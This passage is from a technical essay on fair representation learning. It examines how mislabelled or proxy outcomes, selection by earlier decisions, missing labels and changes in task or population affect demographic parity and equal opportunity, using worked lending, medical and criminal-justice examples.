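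The result also holds for an encoding that shows only whether the best classifier would accept someone. Across both groups, 76.5% of the people with the favourable value have Ỹ = 1, so a downstream user who trains on the recorded outcomes would accept them. A user who also learned each person's group would find the 36% figure and refuse the disadvantaged group.

Blum and Stangl state that demographic parity cannot recover the best classifier, but their counterexample depends on people missing from the data, not on wrongly recorded outcomes. If half of each group is positive and the data omit half the positives in one group, a perfect classifier accepts a third of that group's sample and half of the other's. Mislabelling doesn't change the sample's features, so in their model the best classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups. The steps of their proof then also work for demographic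 parity, under the same condition.

That conclusion depends on equal base rates, which are central to the original theorem. When base rates differ, even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, and an imperfect one may also violate equal opportunity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal opportunity result to arbitrary data distributions and classes of models, provided that the most accurate model in the class is fair and robust.

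Reweighting is a simpler remedy. It gives each recorded positive in the disadvantaged group more weight until the groups' recorded base rates match. This works when mislabelling is the only problem, but it can fail when people are also missing from the data. In Blum and Stangl's example, a quarter of the disadvantaged group has Y = 1, but half of those people are recorded as Y = 0, and two thirds of the true negatives are missing. The recorded base rate is still one quarter, so reweighting changes nothing.

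Mislabelling can do considerable harm if it is not corrected. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabelled between 0 and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positives as negatives in the training data. This affected equal opportunity substantially more than removing members of the group did, and even a 20% error rate could have a sizable effect.

### Defaulters whom the records count as repayers

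Errors in the other direction are worse for equal opportunity. Suppose the records wrongly list 100 of the 700 defaulters in group 1 as repayers, again at random. Group 1 now has 400 recorded repayers, of whom 300 are real, and

recorded TPR₁ = 0.75 × TPR₁ + 0.25 × FPR₁.

An encoder with perfect information about who would repay has a recorded true positive rate of 1 in group 0 and 0.75 in group 1. The recorded gap is therefore 0.25, although the real gap is 0. Training could close the recorded gap by accepting all 700 defaulters in group 1, or by refusing 150 of the 600 repayers in group 0. Refusing the repayers produces fewer recorded errors (250 instead of 600), so the encoder learns to refuse them.

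| Encoding | Recorded equal opportunity gap | Real equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the true outcome | 0.25 | 0 |
| Trained for equal opportunity on the records | 0 | 0.25 |

The encoder has aligned group 0's repayers with a mixture of group 1's repayers and defaulters. Equalized odds still equalizes false positive rates, because the remaining recorded defaulters are a random sample of the real ones, but its true positive constraint has the same fault. Demographic parity still gives equal acceptance rates. Real repayers in group 1 also remain the best candidates for that group's acceptances, since all of them are recorded as repaying (Ỹ = 1), compared with one in seven defaulters.

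Even a few such errors can be ruinous if the groups are otherwise identical and the encoder does not receive A. Let w be the share of group 1's recorded repayers who are real. Z has the same distribution among real repayers in both groups, so the recorded gap of any classifier is

(1 − w) × |TPR − FPR|.

Closing the recorded gap exactly requires TPR = FPR for every classifier, so Z can contain no information about repayment. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) proves a version of this for a single classifier. An owner who tolerates a small gap can keep that information in Z if errors in the recorded outcome are rare. For instance, with w = 0.95, no classifier has a recorded gap above 0.05.

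Their first example has two groups with the same features and true outcomes, and the records list 70% of group B's negatives as positives. They say the best classifier with equal recorded true positive rates accepts half of the true positives. By their own counts, accepting everyone fits the records better, with 110 errors instead of 250. The conclusion holds either way, because every deterministic classifier that meets the constraint is right about only half of group A, whose records are correct.

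Wang and colleagues also changed 30% of women's outcomes in the Adult data, in both directions, and then trained a classifier for equal true positive rates. The reported rates imply that Y = 1 means a low income here. The gap between the sexes fell from 4.7 to 1.8 percentage points, but accuracy for men, whose outcomes they had not changed, fell from 80.4% to 73.0%. The classifier wrongly assigned a low income to 84% of high-earning men, up from 47%.

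An owner who knows w can correct the alignment. In the example with 100 mislabelled defaulters, the distribution of Z among group 1's real repayers is

P(Z | Y = 1, A = 1) = [P(Z | Ỹ = 1, A = 1) − (1 − w) × P(Z | Ỹ = 0, A = 1)] / w.

Checking a random sample of recorded repayers would give an estimate of w. Other methods try to infer the true outcomes. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) represents the process that corrupts the data as a network of probabilities, and trains a model to predict the uncorrupted outcomes. *GFLC* (2025) uses a graph to correct the labels, and describes several earlier methods for errors that differ between groups. All of these depend on assumptions about how the errors arose.

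*De-biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) builds such an assumption into an encoder. The encoder produces one encoding that should be independent of the group and a second that contains the group information. An example gets less weight in training when the second encoding confidently predicts its recorded outcome. If that encoding contains only the group, a repayer in the lending population gets a weight of 0.4 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1, and a defaulter gets 0.6 and 0.3. After weighting, half of each group appears to repay, whether the original difference in base rates was real or came from bad records.

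### When the data measure something else

Many data sets record only a proxy for the outcome that matters. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that a widely used American health algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

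Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients in each group need extra care, and the only patients with high costs are 320 of those 400 in group 0 and 200 in group 1. An encoding that perfectly predicts high costs satisfies equal opportunity for the recorded outcome, but it selects 80% of the patients who need care in group 0 and 50% in group 1. The errors are systematic because the features that predict cost, such as past hospital visits, also determine whose needs go unrecorded.

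Demographic parity would give both groups the same number of places, which is correct in this example because need is equally common in both. But it would not ensure that group 1's extra places went to the patients who need them, because an encoder trained to predict costs might be unable to identify those patients.

Criminal justice data have a similar problem, because courts can observe rearrest but not reoffending. If the favourable outcome is that a person does not reoffend, someone who reoffends without being caught is wrongly labelled positive. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call such people "hidden recidivists". They cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.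 For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor.

Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed ProPublica's data on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica's journalists had found that the tool wrongly classified black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Critics attributed this partly to different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues asked what would follow if the two groups reoffended equally often. For that to be true, 12% of white defendants would have to have reoffended without it being recorded. For simplicity, they assumed no false arrests and complete records for black defendants. Under most assumptions about which white defendants had unrecorded offences, the disparities would be larger than those in the records.

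The result depends heavily on that unknown. COMPAS classified 77% of white defendants without a rearrest as low-risk. If 40% of white defendants were rearrested, Fogliato and colleagues' bounds put the true positive rate, here the share of those who really did not reoffend that COMPAS classified as low-risk, between 71% and 96%. The records alone cannot narrow this range, so an encoder aligned on rearrest could have a large equal opportunity gap for reoffending that no test on the same data would reveal.

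### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

A lender usually knows the outcome only for people who received a loan. Suppose 400 of group 0's 600 repayers have a strong credit file, compared with 100 of group 1's 300. An earlier lender accepted everyone in group 0 but only people with a strong file in group 1. A new lender who accepts all strong files gets these results:

| Repayers compared | True positive rate, group 0 | True positive rate, group 1 |
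|---|---|---|
| Those who received a loan earlier | 0.67 | 1 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Because group 1 appears to have the advantage in the available data, training for equal opportunity would push the encoder to favour group 0, which already has the higher rate. An owner who has the features of all applicants, including those refused, can still align whole groups for demographic parity.

Weighting the accepted applicants can sometimes correct the equal opportunity comparison. If the earlier lender accepted 20% of applicants of a certain kind, each accepted applicant of that kind counts five times. This works only if the data include everything that influenced both the earlier decision and repayment, and if every applicant had some chance of a loan. Here group 1 applicants with weak files had no chance, so weighting cannot recover their outcomes. The new lender would have to accept a few of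 them at random to learn how often they repay.

A decision can also change the outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes teachers who use a model to find pupils likely to fail an exam. Every pupil who is tutored passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, 60 of each would pass without help, and the other 40 boys all get a tutor. The records then show 100 boys and 60 girls passing. Measured against these records, even a model that perfectly predicts who would pass without help has a true positive rate of 0.6 for boys and 1 for girls.

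The solution is to compare pupils by the outcome they would have had without help. Let Y⁰ be that outcome. The counterfactual form of equal opportunity is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y⁰ = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y⁰ = 1).

Counterfactual equalized odds applies the same condition to people with Y⁰ = 0 as well, and *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) defines an approximate version that allows a limited gap between groups for each outcome. To make counterfactual equal opportunity hold for every classifier that uses Z, the owner aligns the distribution of Z across groups among people with Y⁰ = 1. For loans, the relevant outcome is the one each applicant would have had if accepted.

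Nobody can observe Y⁰ for a pupil who had a tutor, so the owner has to estimate it. Let T be 1 for people who received help, π(X) the estimated probability of receiving it, and s₀(X) the predicted probability of a favourable outcome without it. Coston and colleagues combine these into an estimate for each person:

φ = s₀(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] × (Y − s₀(X)).

For people who received help, φ is the prediction. For the others, φ is the prediction plus a correction based on its error. A group's counterfactual true positive rate is then the average of Ŷ × φ divided by the average of φ. This estimate is called doubly robust because it remains valid in large samples if either π or s₀ is correct. An owner could also use φ as a weight when aligning Z. However, φ can be negative or far above 1 when almost everyone of a certain kind received help, which would make training unstable. The method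 also cannot correct for an unrecorded factor that influenced both the help and the outcome.

Coston and colleagues tested what happens when the owner ignores this distinction. In 100,000 artificial cases, 71% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 received help that greatly reduced the risk of harm. They started with a model of risk without help and adjusted its scores to satisfy equalized odds on the recorded outcomes:

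| Average risk score | Group 0, before | Group 1, before | Group 0, after | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who would come to harm without help | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| People who would be safe without help | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The original scores satisfied the counterfactual criterion, but the adjusted ones did not. After the adjustment, vulnerable people in group 0, who had been less likely to get help, had lower risk scores than vulnerable people in group 1. Coston and colleagues prove that equalized odds on recorded outcomes implies the counterfactual version only under a balance condition that is unlikely to hold when the groups receive help at different rates or benefit from it differently.

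They found a related problem in more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. A model trained on recorded outcomes underestimated the risk in cases that investigators had successfully dealt with. If it had selected half of all calls for investigation, the share that was actually investigated, it would have missed nearly 50% of the cases serious enough for a child to be placed outside the home. A model trained to predict the risk if no investigation took place would have missed 27%.

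### People with no recorded outcome

Sometimes outcomes are missing. If the chance that an outcome is missing depends only on the outcome and the group, the earlier cancellation applies again, and the known repayers in each group are a random sample of all its repayers. The owner can align Z on them without filling in the missing outcomes. The main drawback is a smaller sample.

Training for demographic parity can directly use people whose outcomes are unknown. For equal opportunity, the owner can train a model on people with known outcomes, use it to estimate everyone else's probability of repaying, and weight each of them by that probability in the alignment penalty. A person with an estimated 70% chance of repaying then counts as 0.7 of a repayer.

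These weights have to be accurate for each combination of group and encoding. Suppose the model can only give everyone in group 0 a 60% chance and everyone in group 1 a 30% chance. The average is right in both groups, but because everyone in a group has the same weight, the weighted distribution of Z is the same as the whole group's, and the owner would unknowingly be training for demographic parity. If the owner can choose whom to follow up, they can check the predictions against outcomes from a random sample and use that sample in the formula for φ to correct them.

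Another approach, called positive and unlabelled learning, suits data in which recorded positives are reliable but recorded negatives are not. It treats the negatives as people with unknown outcomes. If the records miss a random share ν of a group's positives,

P(Ỹ = 1 | X, A) = (1 − ν) × P(Y = 1 | X, A).

A model of the recorded outcome therefore ranks people correctly within the group but underestimates their chances of repaying. With a third of group 1's repayers missing from the records, an applicant with an estimated 40% chance really has a 60% chance. Dividing the estimate by 1 − ν corrects this, but the owner needs another source of information, such as an audit, to estimate ν. Fogliato and colleagues place their analysis of hidden recidivists in this field, but they don't assume that ν is constant, because police may be more likely to catch some people than others.

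### Accurate outcomes that reflect past injustice

Suppose the records are correct, and 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would repay. The difference may exist because employers and banks excluded group 1 for decades, leaving its members with lower incomes and fewer savings. An equal opportunity encoding protects the 300 people in group 1 who would repay today, but not those who would have been able to repay if their group had been treated fairly. If loans help people build wealth, lending to 60% of one group and 30% of the other may also preserve the difference.

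This is a strong argument for demographic parity because it would still hold if outcomes were measured better. It differs from the argument that the true base rates are equal and the records are wrong. Blum and Stangl make that assumption for some alleged crimes, citing evidence that groups with very different arrest rates commit them about equally often. In that case, a perfect predictor of the true outcome would satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity. When the true base rates differ, demographic parity gives up some accuracy to distribute loans more equally.

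One reply is that equal acceptance rates can hide errors within groups, as they did for the lender that chose carefully in group 0 and at random in group 1. The owner can prevent this by requiring equal opportunity as well. But the earlier encoding that met both criteria, with an acceptance rate of 0.6, resulted in loans to 300 people in group 1 who would default. Whether these loans are a benefit depends on how default affects the borrowers and who covers the loss. A public guarantee fund could justify them more easily than a lender that would repossess the borrowers' homes.

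The argument also changes when the decision provides help. Coston and colleagues describe a girl who is likely to fail an exam because parents or teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as though she had been a boy could remove her from the list for tutoring, but she needs a tutor because of her actual risk, even if its cause is unjust. An owner therefore has to know whether a classifier will use the encoding to reward people for a good outcome or to prevent a bad one.

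American rules on selection rates are closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity, but federal support for them is weakening. Under the four-fifths rule, set out in federal guidelines issued in 1978, an employer's selection rate for one group is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A perfect predictor in the lending population would have acceptance rates of 0.6 and 0.3, a ratio of 50%, which is well below that threshold. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidance, which appears to be the 1978 guidelines. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing cases based on unequal effects without discriminatory intent, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination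 Cases*. Neither step repeals the federal employment statute that allows such claims. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires annual audits of automated hiring tools that compare selection or scoring rates by sex and race, but it sets no minimum ratio.

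## New tasks and new populations

Downstream users may predict an outcome that the owner never considered, or apply the encoder to people unlike those in the training data. Demographic parity is more reliable than equal opportunity when the outcome changes, but often less reliable when the population changes.

### A new outcome for the same people

Marginal alignment guarantees demographic parity for any task on the same population, but conditional alignment guarantees equal opportunity only for the outcome used in training. On a new outcome, the equal opportunity gap can be as large as 1.

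Suppose a lender's encoder gives the value w to everyone who would default and splits the repayers in each group evenly between u and v. Every classifier on the encoding Z then satisfies equalized odds for repayment. Each group has 1,000 people, with 600 repayers in group 0 and 300 in group 1. An employer uses the same encoding to predict who will do well in a job. The only people who would do well are the 300 in group 0 with the value u and the 150 in group 1 with the value v. Across both groups, 300 of the 450 people with u would do well, compared with 150 of the 450 with v. An employer who wants to make the fewest mistakes therefore hires only the people with u. They include every good worker in group 0 and none in group 1, so the equal opportunity gap is 1.

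The guarantee partly holds if the new outcome is close to the old one. Suppose that in each group, at least 95% of the people with the old favourable outcome also have the new one, and at least 95% of those with the new one also have the old. Switching outcomes then changes the distribution of Z among people with the favourable outcome by a total variation distance of at most 0.05 in each group, so an encoding aligned exactly on the old outcome has an equal opportunity gap of at most 0.10 on the new one.

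### LAFTR on ten medical conditions

Madras and colleagues tested reusing representations on the insurance and medical records described earlier, with patients above and below 70 as the groups. They trained LAFTR with its equalized odds loss. The outcome was whether a patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of dying in the next several years, was zero. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the raw data from the representation, because otherwise the adversary would have removed everything unrelated to the index. They left out the classifier that predicts the index because training worked better in practice without it, but they still gave the index to the adversary.

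They then froze the encoder and used about 20,000 patients from the test set for ten new tasks. Each task was to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for a particular condition that year. The conditions were the ten most common of 46, and between 9% and 60% of patients had claimed for each. For each condition, they trained a small network on the encodings with no fairness constraint and tested it on held-out patients.

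The four comparison models were:

- a network trained on the raw data for each condition;
- an encoder taken from a network that predicted the Charlson index, with no fairness training;
- the same kind of encoder with a fairness penalty on the network's predictions;
- an encoder trained against an adversary that received the predictions and the outcome but not Z.

The table gives the equalized odds gap, summed over the two outcomes, in percentage points. The conditions appear under the data set's codes, starting with the one where LAFTR's gap was largest.

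| Condition | LAFTR | Raw data | Plain encoder | Penalty on predictions | Adversary on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAB3 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 47.8 |
| MSC2A3 | 28.1 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 37.8 |
| NEUMENT | 19.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 33.2 | 45.0 |
| ARTHSPIN | 18.8 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 33.7 |
| SKNAUT | 15.5 | 32.4 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 31.5 |
| GIBLEED | 11.0 | 18.9 | 17.6 | 14.1 | 18.7 |
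| MISCHRT | 9.5 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| RESPR4 | 5.1 | 18.1 | 16.0 | 22.3 | 9.1 |
| INFEC4 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| TRAUMA | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Average | 15.8 | 26.1 | 24.4 | 23.2 | 24.9 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten conditions and was close to the best on the other three. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the other models'. Its average gap was 39% below that of the network trained on raw data, although the paper's text reports an improvement of about 20%. The two methods that constrained only predictions did little better than the plain encoder, which supports the earlier argument for giving Z to the adversary.

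These results are evidence that fairness can carry over to new tasks, but they do not guarantee it. LAFTR's bound covers only the Charlson index, because the adversary compared patients with the same value of that index. Nothing in the training prevented a large gap among patients with a given condition, and for METAB3 the gap was still 43.9 points. The ten tasks also used the same patients and two age groups, and many of the conditions probably correlate with the index.

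Madras and colleagues got similar results with their other losses, so conditioning on the index may have mattered less than hiding age in general. They do not establish which tasks allow fairness to transfer. An owner interested in equal opportunity also needs the gap among people with the favourable outcome, but the table combines it with the gap among everyone else.

### Demographic parity on unknown tasks

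In practice, even demographic parity can fail on a new task, because training rarely aligns the groups exactly. Luo and colleagues used the same records with sex as the group, tuned several encoders for predicting the Charlson index, and then used the encodings to predict age. LAFTR, Song and colleagues' method and a third encoder exceeded their demographic parity limits more often on the new task. Luo and colleagues suggest that these encoders had fitted the constraint too closely to the original task. Their own method stayed within its limits. It tests the encoding against an adversary that predicts the group, and this test does not depend on a task.

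Marginal alignment can also help with equal opportunity on an unknown task if Z predicts the new outcome well. Suppose the groups have exactly the same distribution of Z, and no two people with different outcomes share a value of Z. Let R be the set of values that belong to people with the favourable outcome. Both groups have the same distribution of Z within R, so every classifier on Z has equal true positive rates. Both groups also have the same probability of falling in R, so their base rates must be equal for this case to occur.

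In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) extend this to approximate cases. They measure how far Z is from exact marginal alignment and from perfect prediction of the new outcome, and prove that the equal opportunity gap is at most a constant times the larger of the two. The constant depends on the base rates and the sizes of the groups. They also use linear programming to calculate the tightest possible bound on this gap. Their experiments on tabular data and photographs produced fairer predictions for outcomes they had not used in training.

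The limit provides little information about tasks that Z predicts badly. Shen and colleagues reply that nobody is likely to deploy an inaccurate classifier. This is reasonable to assume of an indifferent vendor, but an adversarial vendor does not need accuracy and might deploy one anyway.

### One encoding for two known tasks

An owner who knows both tasks in advance could try to align Z for both, but *Impossibility results for fair representations* proves that, for equalized odds, this usually conflicts with accuracy. If an encoding allows perfect predictions on two different tasks, and every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both, then the groups must have equal base rates on both tasks.

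To see why, divide each group into four parts. Let B be the share of the group with both favourable outcomes, F the share with only the first, S the share with only the second and N the share with neither. Because Z allows perfect predictions, each true outcome is itself a classifier on Z. Equalized odds must therefore hold when the first outcome serves as a prediction of the second, and the other way round:

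| Prediction | True outcome | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | Second outcome | B / (B + S) | F / (F + N) |
| Second outcome | First outcome | B / (B + F) | S / (S + N) |

Each of these four rates has to be the same in both groups, so the ratios of B to S, F to N, B to F and S to N must be the same too. Since the four shares add up to 1, each share is also the same in both groups, and so are the base rates B + F and B + S.

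This version of the argument assumes that all four kinds of people exist. The paper's claim that the other cases work the same way has an exception. If the second outcome is the opposite of the first, such as defaulting instead of repaying, B and N are both 0. An encoding equal to the first outcome then satisfies equalized odds for both tasks at any base rates. This exception matters little in practice, because predicting one outcome also predicts the other.

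### The same argument for equal opportunity

The paper does not work out what happens under equal opportunity alone. Adapting its proof means keeping only the true positive rates, B / (B + S) and B / (B + F). If some people in each group have both favourable outcomes, dividing one rate by the other shows that

(B + F) / (B + S)

must be the same in both groups. This is the first task's base rate divided by the second's. With p for the base rates on the first task and p′ for those on the second, the condition becomes

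p₀ / p₁ = p₀′ / p₁′.

The base rates can therefore differ between groups, as long as they differ by the same factor on both tasks. If nobody has both favourable outcomes, both true positive rates are 0 and the argument imposes no condition.

For example, let the first task be repayment, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and the second be job performance, with base rates of 0.4 and 0.2. Both ratios are 2. Suppose each group divides as follows:

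| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay and do well in the job | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Would only repay | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Would only do well in the job | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.65 |

In both groups, half of the people who would repay would do well in the job, and 75% of those who would do well would repay. An encoding that reveals both outcomes for everyone therefore satisfies equal opportunity on both tasks, whatever classifier a lender or employer trains. It does not satisfy equalized odds. Of the people who would default, 25% in group 0 and 7% in group 1 would do well in the job, so a lender that approves the people who would do well in the job has unequal false positive rates.

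Now suppose 40% of each group would do well in the job, so the ratio for this task is 1 instead of 2. If anyone would both repay and do well in the job, no encoding can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and satisfy equal opportunity on both. If half of the repayers in each group would still do well, then 75% of the good workers in group 0 would repay, but only 37.5% of those in group 1. An employer that hires the people who would repay therefore has an equal opportunity gap of 0.375. A different overlap between the outcomes could move part of this gap to the lending task, but the gap would disappear from both tasks only if nobody had both favourable outcomes.

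The ratios must match, and the overlap between the outcomes must also be in proportion. The ratios did not match for the bank that wanted to predict who could repay a loan twice as large. Its base rates were 0.6 and 0.3 for the ordinary loan, but 0.30 and 0.03 for the larger one.

An owner can avoid the conflict by accepting less accurate predictions or by releasing a separate encoding for each task. Separate encodings help only if no user can combine them, because combining them would again allow perfect predictions on both tasks.

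### When only the base rates change

Equal opportunity has an advantage when the population changes and the task stays the same. Suppose a group's base rate changes, but the distribution of Z stays the same among its repayers and among its defaulters. Every classifier's true positive rate for the group then stays the same, because it depends only on the repayers. An encoding aligned on Y = 1 remains aligned, even if lenders train new classifiers on the new population. The same reasoning applies to equalized odds.

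Acceptance rates do change, because they average over repayers and defaulters in proportion to their numbers. When a group's base rate changes, its acceptance rate changes by

change in base rate × (TPR − FPR).

The earlier encoding accepted half of each group. In group 0 it accepted 500 of the 600 repayers and no defaulters, so the true positive rate was 0.83. If the base rate in group 0 falls from 60% to 40%, the encoding accepts 333 of the 400 repayers. Group 1 has not changed, so the encoding still accepts 500 people there.

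| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, group 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Acceptance rate, group 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0.17 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The encoding no longer satisfies demographic parity, but its equal opportunity gap is unchanged. To restore parity, the owner would have to retrain the encoder on the new population.

A change in the relative sizes of the groups affects neither criterion, because both compare rates within groups. *Impossibility results for fair representations* argues that an encoding designed for a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other cannot guarantee demographic parity at a bank branch where the ratio of applicants is 80 to 37. But if the representation Z has the same distribution in both groups, and each group's distribution is the same at the branch as in training, parity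 still holds there. Parity can fail if the people who apply at the branch differ from others in their group.

### When the people themselves change

Equal opportunity also fails if the mix of repayers changes. Suppose an encoder gives half of the repayers in each group the value u and the other half the value v. A new branch then attracts different customers, and only 20% of the repayers in group 1 have u. A lender that accepts only applicants with u now has a true positive rate of 0.2 in group 1 and 0.5 in the other group.

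*Impossibility results for fair representations* shows that a change in population can raise the demographic parity gap to its maximum of 1. Any classifier that accepts some people and refuses others must accept someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. If half of a population is like the first person and half is like the second, the gap is 1. Therefore, no encoding that distinguishes between people can guarantee demographic parity in every population.

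The paper proves a similar result for equalized odds. For equal opportunity, the two people in the construction must both have Y = 1, so the classifier has to accept only some of the people with the favourable outcome. An encoding avoids this only if it gives everyone with Y = 1 the same value, as an encoding equal to the true outcome does. Real data seldom predict outcomes well enough to allow such an encoding.

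The proofs use extreme populations, and smaller changes have less effect on the fairness gaps. If each group's distribution of Z among people with Y = 1 changes by at most 0.05 in total variation distance, no classifier's equal opportunity gap can grow by more than 0.10. The same limit applies to the demographic parity gap if each whole group's distribution of Z changes by at most 0.05. An owner who has samples from both populations can test for such changes, although the number of people with Y = 1 again limits the precision.

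Luo and colleagues' certificates assume that the training data and future data come from the same population. Their demographic parity guarantee does not use outcomes, so it still holds if the relationship between people's features and the outcome changes. Luo and colleagues leave changes in the features or the groups to future work.

### Outcomes that cause the features

The example with changing base rates assumed that repayers and defaulters in each group keep their old distributions of Z. This assumption is most plausible when the outcome causes the features. For instance, pneumonia changes how a chest X-ray looks, and it does so in much the same way whether the disease is common or rare.

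Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, study this case. They assume that the outcome and the group both affect the features, and that the association between outcome and group can vary from one population to another while the overall base rate stays the same. Let Lₐᵧ be a model's average loss for people in group a with outcome y. Its average loss for the whole population is

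Σᵧ P(Y = y) × [P(A = 0 | Y = y) × L₀ᵧ + P(A = 1 | Y = y) × L₁ᵧ].

If the model's scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, L₀ᵧ equals L₁ᵧ. The expression in brackets then has the same value however the groups are divided between the two outcomes, so the model performs equally well in all these populations. A model that uses the group as a shortcut may do better on the training population, but it can do much worse on other populations.

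Makar and D'Amour also assume that the features affected by the outcome can be recovered from X. Under this assumption, the best model whose loss stays constant satisfies equalized odds. It violates demographic parity in every population where outcome and group are associated, so imposing parity gives up some of this stable performance.

Their result requires equal distributions for both outcomes. Equal opportunity alone keeps the loss constant only among people with Y = 1. In the earlier encoding with values r, s and t, a lender that accepts r and s refuses 10% of repayers in both groups, but its false positive rates are 0.3 and 0.8. With 1,000 people in each group and base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, it refuses 90 repayers and makes 680 bad loans. If the base rates become 0.8 and 0.1, the lender still refuses 90 of the 900 repayers, but it makes 780 bad loans.

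### A test on chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested this on 21,232 chest X-ray studies of patients who had pneumonia or were healthy. They selected the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They tested each model on six populations, in which the share of women among pneumonia patients ranged from 10% to 95%.

An ordinary network did best on the training population but got rapidly worse as the association weakened or reversed. An MMD penalty for marginal alignment made the model rely on sex in the opposite direction. A conditional penalty reduced the dependence on sex, though exact conditional alignment would have removed it. One likely reason is that batches of 64 contained, on average, only about two men with pneumonia.

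The most stable model used a weighted penalty. Each patient counted in proportion to

P(Y) × P(A) / P(Y, A),

which makes outcome and group independent in the weighted data. The penalty then compared the groups as a whole, so it did not have to divide each batch by outcome. This model did worse than the ordinary network on the training population, but better on the populations least like it. It also had smaller equalized odds gaps than the model with the conditional penalty.

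As with the fully balanced sample, aligning the weighted groups does not by itself enforce equal error rates. Makar and D'Amour rely on the weighted prediction loss to steer training toward equalized odds. They suggest comparing the conditional penalty on training and validation data, and switching to the weighted version if the two values are far apart. Very uneven base rates can also make the weights unstable.

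### Features that cause the outcome

In other tasks, the features cause the outcome, as when income and savings affect whether someone repays a loan. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that a different kind of alignment can be appropriate for these tasks.

They start from a model whose prediction for a person would stay the same if that person's group were different and everything not caused by the group stayed the same. Such a model can use only the features that the group does not affect. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so they ask which statistical pattern this model would leave in ordinary data:

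| How the data arise | Pattern in the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| The outcome causes the features | Independent of group given the outcome (equalized odds) |
| The features cause the outcome, and an unobserved factor affects both outcome and group | Independent of group (demographic parity) |
| The features cause the outcome, and the sample selects people by outcome and group | Independent of group given the outcome (equalized odds) |

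The last row also requires that the group adds no useful information beyond the association created by the selection.

A lending example shows why conditioning can be wrong in the middle row. Suppose people repay if they have either a steady job or help from a wealthy family. Steady jobs are equally common in both groups, but wealthy families are more common in group 0. A model that uses only the job gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. But among people who repay, those in group 1 are more likely to have a steady job, because fewer of them have family help. The model therefore has a higher true positive rate in group 1, and training for equal opportunity would penalise it for using a feature unrelated to group.

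Veitch and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the best such model on the training population is also the best such model on a new one. The causal relationships and the overall base rate must be the same in both populations. When features cause the outcome, the association between group and outcome must also come entirely from the unobserved factor or the selection. If it comes from the unobserved factor, that factor's effect on the outcome must simply add to the effect of the features.

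Their experiments used text, with properties of the writing in place of groups of people. In one, they predicted review scores after altering the words "the" and "a" to carry a random signal. The score causes the text, so under the theory a conditional penalty should work better than a marginal one. Changing the signal altered 1.4% of predictions with the conditional penalty and at least 2.8% with a marginal one.

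Another task was to predict whether a product review was for clothing, with the review's sentiment as the protected property. Here the product affects the text, and the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to changes in sentiment. In a different task, the model predicted how many readers would find a review helpful, which the text affects. The marginal penalty then gave the best results on new populations, while a model with no penalty did worse than chance when the association between sentiment and helpfulness reversed strongly.

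These results support conditioning on the outcome in tasks such as diagnosis from images, but less clearly in lending. They also depend on a causal diagram that the data cannot confirm. Even in medicine, the same heart condition can look very different on a child's electrocardiogram and an adult's, as Makar and D'Amour point out. In lending, a group's history may affect its members' income, which helps predict repayment. Removing that information makes the model less dependent on the group but can reduce its accuracy in every population.

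### One model for many data sets

Tabular foundation models are another way to handle new tasks and populations. Their developers train one network on very many tables. A user then supplies labelled examples from a new table, and the network uses them to predict outcomes for other people without further training. The network's encoding of each person therefore depends on the examples, which can come from the new population.

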